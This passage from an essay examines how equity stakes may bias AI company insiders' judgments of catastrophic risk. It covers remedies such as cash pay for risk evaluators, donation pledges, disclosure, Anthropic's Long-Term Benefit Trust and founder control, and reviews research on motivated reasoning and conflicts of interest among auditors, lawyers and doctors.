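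Suppose an outsider's estimates are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 4 points, so their mean squared error is 16. An insider who knows more might have a standard deviation of 2, which makes her mean squared error 4 plus the square of her bias. Her error is lower than the outsider's as long as her bias is less than about 3.5 points.

That is a lot of room. The insider who put three quantities 20 percent too low ended up about 3 points out, so her mean squared error would be 9 + 4, or 13, and she would still beat the outsider. Yet she took a harmful company for a helpful one. Someone deciding whether the company should exist cares mostly about which side of zero the answer falls on. If errors follow a bell curve and the insider's bias is 3 points in the company's favour, the two judges get the direction right this often:

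| True effect of the company | Insider is right | Outsider is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raises risk by 5 points | 84% | 89% |
| Raises risk by 1 point | 16% | 60% |
| Lowers risk by 1 point | 98% | 60% |
| Lowers risk by 5 points | over 99% | 89% |

If the effect is 1 point and is equally likely to be good or bad, the insider is right 57 percent of the time and the outsider 60 percent. If it is 5 points, the insider is right 92 percent of the time and the outsider 89 percent. Both gaps are small, but nearly all the insider's mistakes favor the company. She rarely judges a helpful company harmful, and she misses most of the slightly harmful ones. A listener who knew that the bias was exactly 3 points could add 3 to the insider's estimate and get a more reliable judgment than the outsider's in every case, but nobody has measured the bias.

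Averaging more people's estimates improves accuracy more for outsiders than for insiders. The average of several independent outsiders has a variance of 16 divided by their number, so two of them reduce the squared error to 8. Averaging insiders removes their noise but leaves any bias they share, and a shared bias of 3 points keeps the squared error above 9 however many insiders are included. On these numbers, the average of two independent outsiders would be more accurate than the average of Anthropic's entire staff. Real outsiders are less independent, because they read the same articles and one another's posts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging any number of them could not reduce the squared error below 9.6, and the staff's average would be slightly more accurate. Outsiders may also have a bias of their own.

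A standard deviation of 2 also favors the insider, because it assumes she knows more about the race as well as about her company's safety work. Suppose that 12 of the outsider's variance of 16 comes from uncertainty about the race and 4 from uncertainty about the safety work. An insider who measured the safety work perfectly but knew no more than the outsider about the race would have a variance of 12. She would beat the outsider only if her bias was under 2 points. With a bias of 3, she would score 21 to the outsider's 16. In that example her whole bias came from the race estimate, so a listener would do best to ask her about the safety work and someone else about the race.

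### What companies could publish

Readers can judge published evidence for themselves, so an insider's knowledge is a reason to trust her only when she can't share it. Companies can share more of what their insiders know than they usually do.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) disclosed the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text after their initial training. Companies normally guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored around 0.76 had begun to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. According to a footnote, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls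 For Common AI Safety Limits*, progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing the research.

These figures bear on A. Outsiders estimating the pace of the race previously had to work from released models, but can now use OpenAI's own curve. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He also used the figures to argue for common limits on development. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company and quoted Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, as saying that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic.

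One company's curve is limited evidence about the others. Hindustan Times reported that no comparable figures were available from other companies. Scores may also be hard to compare because companies train on different data and divide text into different units. OpenAI chose what to publish and tested the models on its own unpublished code, so readers can't repeat the measurement. They still have to trust the company, but an outside evaluator could check its number more readily than an opinion.

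Companies could treat much of the evidence about S in the same way. They could publish an account of every serious incident after fixing the weakness behind it, and a list of the safety proposals they rejected, with reasons. They can't publish the models without helping thieves and rivals, but they can let outsiders test them. If a company could safely release evidence but doesn't, its claim that the evidence would persuade critics deserves little weight. An employee's silence is different, because her employer may forbid her to speak. According to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements.

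Insiders would still know some things that outsiders don't, however much their companies published. Leaders would say different things in meetings if they knew the public would read the minutes. By working at a company, people also get a sense of whether a particular executive means what he says about stopping. That sense is hard to put in writing, and it may be the best evidence of whether the company would stop. But as the same post warns, people who work at a frontier company should expect their views to drift towards those of their colleagues, perhaps too slowly to notice. The drift could be towards the truth, if the colleagues are right, but a newcomer who has begun to share their view is in a poor position to tell.

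## The case for keeping the stake and managing the conflict

Carlsmith expected some of that drift when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with his new colleagues, but he wouldn't promise not to learn from those colleagues. He also took equity, accepting that it might bias him, and left himself room to give it up.

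When a reader pressed him, he agreed that the conflict was real and would be most severe if the company had to decide whether to drop out of the race. He thought refusing equity would solve much of the problem, but the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he valued the freedom it would give him to change careers, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic and that he was giving them weight anyway.

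He planned to keep the equity for now and continue discussing it with colleagues, friends and advisers. He would give it up, or find some more complicated arrangement, if he came to see the downsides differently, if he gained more influence at Anthropic, or if the situation in AI changed. In the meantime, he would try to manage his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left the company or if its shares fell.

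By the time he reconsiders, though, he will have had the stake for longer, and it may be much bigger. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion two months before he joined. At the offer price in November 2026, it was worth about $1.5 trillion counting every option and award, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Each share's value rose by a smaller multiple because the company had issued new ones. Many of the colleagues he meant to consult hold the same shares. He also named the kinds of change that would make him reconsider, such as joining the group that approves releases, but he gave no threshold. If he had written one down before any shares vested, he would find it harder to reinterpret later.

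Publishing his main views on AI risk before he joined gave him one safeguard that most insiders lack. Those views included a probability of at least 10 percent that the technology would destroy humanity's future. If his views later move towards the company's, readers will be able to see the change, though they won't know whether he learned something or gave in to pressure.

Carlsmith also distinguished being unbiased from being visibly unbiased, and said he cared more about being unbiased. A remedy can achieve one without the other. An evaluator who quietly gives away her shares may judge better without becoming more believable. If she publicly refuses them instead, she may still want her colleagues' approval and so be less independent than she looks. One participant in the discussion thought visibility mattered more in Carlsmith's case than in most, since the public might one day need to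 trust his independence.

### Who should go without equity

Carlsmith was unsure which general rule to support, and he distinguished four:

- Frontier companies pay everyone in cash, so no employee holds equity.
- They pay only safety staff in cash, and keep their total pay level with that of other staff.
- They pay safety staff substantially less than other staff.
- They change nothing, and safety staff come under informal pressure to take very large pay cuts voluntarily.

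Paying everyone in cash instead of shares would reduce the conflict of interest most, because it would cover the executives who make the final decisions. It would also be the hardest change to bring about. A company that did it alone would probably lose staff to rivals still offering shares, so the change would require an agreement between companies or a law. But founders and investors would still own the company, and the founders would still run it.

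Paying safety staff less would reduce their financial stake, but it could also leave fewer of them. Carlsmith worried about researchers who have some interest in safety and also care about money. He thought many strong researchers were in this group, and that it would grow as safety problems became more prominent. If safety work pays less than building more capable models, some of them will build the models. But the people who still choose safety work will have shown their commitment by giving up money, so the company would lose some talent and gain some credibility.

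Informal pressure to give up shares has the most effect on the people who least need it, such as a safety researcher who takes critics seriously, and none on an engineer who has never read them. The most conscientious employees end up poorer than their colleagues, while those with the most influence over the company's direction may not change at all. Carlsmith noted that critics could spread the pressure across all staff, which would be fairer, but staff who don't care what the critics think would have no reason to respond.

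### Cash for risk evaluators

Scholl's proposal in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* matches the rule that would pay safety staff in cash without cutting their pay, except that it covers only the people who assess risk. If an evaluator has no shares, a 30 percent fall in the share price costs her nothing as long as the company can still pay her. She therefore has less reason to misread a worrying test result or to keep quiet about one she has read correctly.

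A commenter on the post liked that companies could do this easily. If a company refused such a cheap precaution, outsiders would learn something about its priorities. Start-ups often pay in shares because they are short of cash, but that no longer applies to Anthropic. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Paying 200 evaluators an extra $1 million each in cash would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of those holdings.

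The shares that evaluators already own are a harder problem. Switching their pay to cash next year wouldn't change the $40 million in shares that one of them may already hold, most of which she can't yet sell. Anthropic could buy those shares back or exempt evaluators from the selling restrictions, but the evaluators might then face a large tax bill. When ethics rules require a US government appointee to sell an asset, she can get a certificate that defers the capital gains tax if she reinvests in government bonds or diversified funds. Companies can't offer employees the same deferral without a change in the law. Even a diversified fund would leave an evaluator with some exposure to AI, since technology companies make up so much of the stock market, but her decisions would affect the fund's price far less than they affect the price of Anthropic's shares.

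The usual objection to Scholl's proposal is that an evaluator's salary depends on the same employer. Carlsmith raised it himself, saying that a person paid in cash might still not want to endanger her pay by annoying people. Suppose an evaluator has $40 million in shares, a pause would cost her $12 million of that, and she thinks reporting a danger would raise the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points. Her expected loss on the shares is $1.2 million. If she also thinks the report would raise her chance of being out of work by 10 points, and that she would otherwise earn $1 million a year for five more years, her expected loss in salary is $500,000, for a total of $1.7 million.

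Taking away her shares would remove about 70 percent of this loss. The rest is probably smaller than it looks, because another company would hire her. It would grow if her employer replaced the equity with a higher salary, but a fixed-term contract or a large payment on dismissal would reduce it. No form of pay would prevent her colleagues from resenting her for delaying a launch they had worked on for a year.

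Her report also goes to executives who do hold equity. Cash pay can make them more likely to hear about a danger, but they still decide what to do about it. Because evaluators judge particular models, better evaluations mainly improve the evidence about S, the risk that a company's safety work removes, and provide little evidence about the race.

### Giving the money away

Many insiders plan to donate much of their wealth, and Anthropic encourages this by matching donations. Employees who discussed the scheme publicly in late 2025 said that relatively early hires could pledge up to half their equity and have the company add three times as much, while later hires could pledge up to a quarter with a one-for-one match. One of these employees had made a legally binding pledge to give half to charity.

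The founders' 80 percent pledge, by contrast, is non-binding. A founder who honoured it would still have about $4 billion at the offer price, 100 times the wealth of the employee with $40 million.

A pledge reduces what the donor would lose personally, but a matched pledge can increase the total amount that depends on the share price. The table shows what a 30 percent fall from the offer price would cost donors and charities, assuming that the company matches in shares and that nobody has yet sold any:

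| Holding before the pledge | Share pledged | Match | Donor loses | Charities lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | none | none | $12 million | nothing |
| $40 million, later hire | 25% | 1 to 1 | $9 million | $6 million |
| $40 million, early hire | 50% | 3 to 1 | $6 million | $24 million |
| $19.8 billion, founder | 80% | none | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

The pledge halves the early hire's own loss, but she and her charities together would lose $30 million, two and a half times what she would have lost without the pledge. If she cares about the charities as much as she does about herself, the pledge gives her more reason to want the share price to stay high.

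Pledging can also lead people to hold more shares, which increases their financial stake in the company. One employee believed that many colleagues who had been able to sell some shares early had used the proceeds to exercise more options, because tax rules made this a highly leveraged way to increase what they could eventually give.

Whether this altruistic stake is as harmful as a selfish one depends on how the donor weighs it. A selfish employee might oppose a pause to protect her $12 million, even though each percentage point it took off the risk would save about 80 million lives in expectation. A donor who cares about lives should reach the opposite conclusion. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones can save a life for roughly $5,000. If a pause cut the value of the founders' pledges by 30 percent, charities would lose about $33 billion, which at that price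 would have saved 6.7 million people. So the donor should support the pause if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.08 points. (The real threshold is probably lower, since charities couldn't spend $33 billion at anything like $5,000 a life.)

A pledge to donate is therefore a fairly good remedy for insiders who judge the risk correctly and then act in their own interest. It does less to prevent motivated reasoning, because the donor still has to estimate how much a pause would lower the risk, and she still has a reason to hope that it would hardly help. Donors who fund AI safety have even more room for error, because they can argue that $33 billion of safety research would lower the risk more than a pause would. They might be right, in which case the donations belong in S with the company's other good effects. But nobody can measure the effect of that research well enough to check, and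 donors who enjoy being rich and admired have a motive to believe that they need the money to make AI safe.

Donors can sometimes give away shares and keep the votes attached to them. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity; donors can't take back the money they put in, but they can recommend grants from it. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote more than 4.6 million Anthropic shares held by such funds, worth about $384 million at the offer price. A donor who no longer profits from the shares has less reason to vote selfishly, but the arrangement doesn't bring in people who think differently.

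### Disclosure

Requiring insiders to disclose their stakes would be easier than removing those stakes. Disclosure is meant to let listeners discount what they hear from someone with a conflict. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this by asking people to estimate how much money was in jars of coins, which they saw briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could look more closely, sent them suggestions.

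The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers more when the estimators were accurate, and others more when the estimators guessed high. They told only some estimators that their adviser profited from high guesses. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so they earned less than those who didn't know.

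In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found support for two explanations. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. The researchers also found that listeners discounted biased advice more successfully when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

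Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and more of them turned it down when they knew they would have to disclose it. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure could even make advice less biased where the professional norm was to put clients first. So the effect of disclosure seems to depend on whether people can get rid of the conflict, and on whether disclosing it reminds them of a duty or makes them feel freed from it.

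The advisers in the coin experiments had a fairly good idea of the right answer and adjusted their advice away from it, but an insider who overrates her company's effect on the risk usually doesn't know the right answer, so disclosing her stake can't make her feel freer to depart from it. Disclosure is more likely to affect what she says in public than what she believes. Listeners also learn the direction of a bias from disclosure, but not its size. Someone who learns that an evaluator has $40 million in shares still doesn't know whether to add one point or five to the evaluator's estimate of the risk.

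Most people who follow the subject already know that AI staff own shares, so general disclosures add little. Detailed ones might add more. A company could list the people who approved each model, with the value of each person's shares, and publish a disinterested reviewer's opinion next to theirs. The 2011 experiments suggest that the second opinion would help readers discount the first. The 2014 experiments suggest that some approvers would sell their shares to avoid having the value published, and those sales might do more good than anything readers learned from the disclosure.

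### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's most ambitious remedy is to let people without shares choose most of the board. In an ordinary company, stockholders can elect, remove and sue the directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this works badly when a company's decisions could do great harm to people who have no contract with it, and it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in response. The Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds special Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but gives it no meaningful claim on profits. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday business alone and focus on long-range questions, such as whether executives had reason to check models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market.

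The Trust puts people with different incentives above insiders rather than trying to make the insiders less biased. This could help with both motivated reasoning and silence, but the trustees can act only on what they know. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the Trust's terms as Anthropic's lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees may request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, and the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. This right is broad, but trustees have to know what to ask for. If the staff who write the internal reports share a bias, the trustees will probably read it as fact.

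The trustees also have ties to the company that don't involve money. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. Morley and colleagues write that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about these appointments. A candidate hostile to the company would need to win over trustees who had already been through that process. Trustees are therefore likely to be sympathetic to Anthropic's mission, though not necessarily to every decision the company makes.

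The trustees' expertise is also limited. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre, but most of the others ran organisations in public health, development or policy. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the latest addition is a Harvard astrophysicist. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the Trust still looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Trustees without technical expertise can notice that executives are ignoring their own evaluators, but they may struggle to tell when the evaluators are wrong.

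The trustees also choose directors rather than making the company's decisions themselves, and those directors can hold shares. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's choices is Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Financial Express reports that he had 9,410 Anthropic shares as restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A donor-advised fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Hastings is rich enough that $780,000 is unlikely to sway him, and the fund's money is for charity. Still, it would have been simple to require directors chosen by disinterested trustees to be disinterested too.

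### Who can overrule the trustees

The Tech Portal says that the Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects only three outright. Other shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of the votes, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

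Suppose the trustees decide that Anthropic should stop training its next model and the founders disagree. The trustees can replace their own three directors with people who favour a pause, but they need a fourth vote. The decision could then depend on the seventh director, whom both camps had once found acceptable. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees lose by four votes to three, and they can't remove the director without the consent of a committee that is likely to side with the founders too.

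The trustees also can't dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Empty board seats weaken them further. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the seat was still vacant in early October. The company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so if the board had split three to three on whether to slow down his own company, Amodei would have had the casting vote.

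The oldest criticism of the Trust is that stockholders can override it. Anthropic and its lawyers acknowledged from the start that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe for an untested arrangement and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Critics replied that nobody could judge the failsafe because Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority. At the time, they worried that Amazon and Google, which owned large stakes, might need few allies to reach it. They also pointed out that stockholders might never have to use the power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them.

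Three years later the public still knew little about it. loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which remained unpublished. In late October, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) said the Trust could block major decisions but operated under rules the company had not disclosed.

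Anthropic published its prospectus a few days later. On thezvi's reading, Amazon and Google get Class N shares, which don't carry ordinary votes, so the critics' original fear now looks less serious. But he also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, whose disinterested trustees are there to check those insiders' judgment.

Another kind of stock, Class E, lets employees vote on certain special matters but gives them no money. According to thezvi, they receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This favours people who have shown some willingness to give up wealth, and it probably excludes the most mercenary staff. It also favours those whose chosen charities gain most when the share price rises. If pledging only replaces a personal reason to want the company to grow with a charitable one, Anthropic has given the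 most votes to the employees who made that switch.

### The founders' 50.1 percent

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters however many shares the company sells to the public. Founder LLC owns the share. Financial Express explains that each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use it. Any four of the seven can therefore decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes, so four people with about $20 billion each can outvote everyone else on most stockholder questions.

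Anthropic justifies founder control in its prospectus by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns investors in the filing of decisions that may conflict with the company's financial interests over the short, medium or long term. The argument has some force, because a fund manager who bought shares in November has no duty to Anthropic's mission and may have clients to answer to every quarter. If the founders decided to pause, shareholders who objected couldn't vote them out.

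Founder control protects the company from pressure by people who want more profit, but it leaves the founders' own $139 billion in place and also blocks shareholders who want more caution. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. Meta had spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so the activists could not have won without him.

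Most of Anthropic's rivals have founder control without anything like the Trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX's public listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Anthropic's arrangement at least divides power among seven founders and gives outsiders several board seats. thezvi expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The trustees may therefore gain full control only after the decisions they were meant to oversee have been made.

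### OpenAI's rule

In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making partnership controlled by its original non-profit, and limited how much investors could earn from it. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors might conflict with the mission. This was a more direct approach than Anthropic's, in which trustees can choose only some of the people who decide.

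The rule covered only money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the board and had no direct equity in the company, so by that standard he looked almost disinterested, though few people's reputations depended more on OpenAI's success. The rule also didn't protect directors from people who did have a stake. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors couldn't carry out their decision without employees and investors who had a great deal to lose.

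The partnership no longer exists. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

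This replaced a rule about which directors could vote with a rule about what they could consider when voting. A court or regulator can enforce a ban on owning shares by checking a list of shareholders. Showing that a director took money into account is much harder, particularly if she did so without realizing it. The two boards also began with almost the same members, so most of the people supervising the company also sat on its board.

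The Foundation itself received a stake of about 26 percent in the new corporation, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, to spend on charitable work. If it stopped OpenAI from releasing a model and the company's value fell by 30 percent, the Foundation would lose $39 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases and making AI safer. None of that money would have gone to its directors, but they would have to explain the loss to the people they had promised to help.

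## How far stakes bend judgment in experiments and other professions

Psychology is more relevant than law to whether the prospect of such a loss would sway the Foundation's directors, and to how much cash pay would help an evaluator who keeps the same job and colleagues. Psychologists and economists have run experiments in which they give people a reason to want one answer and measure how far their judgments move. Nobody has run these experiments on the staff of AI companies. Other researchers have compared professionals who had a stake with those who had none.

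Much of this work builds on Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe it only if they succeed. The bias enters as they search their memories for facts and rules that support it. Because the facts are real, people think they are being objective. They don't realise that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they would have remembered different facts, and might have justified the opposite conclusion just as well.

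In one set of experiments that Kunda describes, researchers told some students that introverts do better academically. Those students then recalled their own shy moments faster than other students did. But the outgoing ones still described themselves as outgoing, though slightly less so, because they remembered too much of their own outgoing behavior to believe otherwise.

How much a wish can influence someone's judgment therefore depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a vague trait, such as sensitivity, than on a precise one, and they do it less when a researcher gives them a specific definition of the trait. An Anthropic employee could not convince herself that her company has no competitors, but her wishes could far more easily influence her judgment about what those competitors would have done without it.

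### Reading the file after taking a side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony about a motorcycle accident in Texas. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000 (worth $10 in real money), and the other played the driver. Each predicted what a real judge who read the same file had awarded, and earned a dollar for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with mounting legal fees if they failed.

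Some participants learned their side before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. Most insiders are like the pairs who knew their sides first, because they see much of the evidence about their company after joining it.

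The effect may be smaller than those figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their sides first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical comparison of the two studies favoured no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, because the difference was in the same direction and people's self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of it.

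*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to remove the bias in a later version of the experiment with 98 business students. Without the intervention, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than defendants did, a gap of about 70 percent of the $30,560 the judge had actually awarded. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their predictions differed by only $4,676, and 4 percent of them failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the pairs who made no list. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

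An AI company could easily borrow the exercise by asking its staff to write the best case that the company raises the risk of catastrophe. It would probably work less well there, because many of the business students had not thought about the weaknesses before, while staff at a frontier company have already heard their colleagues' answers to the objections. The effect may also depend on the kind of judgment. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students at twelve American schools and found that debiasing improved their predictions of what a judge would decide but not their opinions about what would be fair.

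Arguing an assigned side can strongly bias students' judgment, even when they have had the role for less than an hour and have no money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned roles in a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case before classmates playing Supreme Court justices. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less when he asked them who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the trader. The students playing justices fell in between. In some classes, he reminded half the students that he now wanted the view of a "neutral, sober observer", but this made no detectable difference.

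In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) simulated negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Background information about the dispute made each side's idea of a fair outcome more self-serving, presumably because each side had more material to choose from. The defence of insiders assumed that their extra knowledge makes their estimates less scattered without changing their bias. If this result carries over to insiders, the knowledge may also increase their bias. In the same experiments, the bias shrank after the two sides had bargained with each other, which gives some support to Joe Carlsmith's plan to keep talking to people who disagree with his colleagues at Anthropic.

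### Professionals and payment for accuracy

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested trained professionals, who might be harder to sway than students. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. They asked half to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and the investor's auditors 21 percent.

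That difference is modest and only just statistically significant. But nobody's fee was at stake, and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The same researchers then ran two experiments in which people played the buyer of a company, the seller, or an agent advising one of them. After giving public advice, each agent made an estimate that only the experimenter would see. Agents were asked to be impartial and earned $3 if they came within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, which had 56 agents, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the agents had only been exaggerating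 in public, both averages should have been close to $14 million.

The biased insider in the earlier example made a larger error than these agents did. She put three quantities 20 percent too low, so her estimate of her company's effect on the race came out 49 percent too low. The agents' average estimates were 26 percent too high and 30 percent too low. But a smaller error would have been enough to mislead her. If the race effect is really 6 points and the company's safety work removes 5, any estimate of the race effect that is more than 17 percent too low makes a harmful company look helpful.

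The agents could also bet on their own accuracy. In the second experiment, 57 percent of them bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were. Buyers' agents in the first experiment said their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

### Bias in others and in oneself

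The agents admitted to some bias, but many people see hardly any in themselves. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported surveys in which people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Some of those who had rated themselves better than average then read how bias could have produced such a rating, but insisted that theirs was accurate.

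Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces this to two habits. People check themselves for bias by looking inward, but bias mostly works without their noticing, so they find no sign of it and conclude that they are unbiased. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees looks biased to them. Critics are just as prone to this, and may find it obvious that money explains an insider's opinion while failing to consider what influences their own.

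Intelligence does not seem to protect people from overlooking their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability did not have a smaller bias blind spot.

Doctors show the same pattern with drug companies. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), Michael Steinman and colleagues asked trainee doctors at a teaching hospital about gifts and visits from sales representatives. Sixty-one percent said that such contact did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed that other doctors were equally unaffected. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their awareness.

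### Drug trials, lunches and bond ratings

Medicine has the largest body of field evidence. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has repeatedly compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by other sources. In the 2017 edition, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues drew on 75 papers. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 60 percent of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 percent of sponsored ones would.

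Not all of that difference comes from biased judgment. Manufacturers may mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work. They can also choose a weak competitor to test against, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored studies and the rest on most standard checks of a trial's quality, so the gap must come from something those checks don't catch. The conclusions of sponsored papers matched their own data less often than those of other papers did, which is the result closest to a bias in judgment.

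Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90 percent of the trials sponsored by a manufacturer, the reported outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. As a result, drug A did better than drug B in one company's trials and worse in another's, so the trials can't all have been right. Yet each could look sound when read alone, because much of the bias was in choices such as the dose of the rival drug.

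Doctors seem to respond to very small gifts. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched records of payments to American doctors with the doctors' prescriptions for four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal from a drug's maker had higher odds of prescribing that drug than doctors who had accepted none, ranging from 18 percent higher for one drug to more than twice as high for another. But the meals may not have caused the difference, because doctors who already like a drug may be more willing to have lunch with its sales representatives, and the representatives choose whom to invite.

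A better test is whether prescribing changes when hospitals restrict sales visits. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) compared doctors at 19 American teaching hospitals that restricted sales representatives with similar doctors elsewhere. Before the restrictions, promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3 percent among the hospitals' doctors. Afterward, that share fell by about 1.7 percentage points more than it did in the comparison group. The visits evidently affected prescribing, but much less than a simple comparison of doctors who did and didn't accept meals would suggest.

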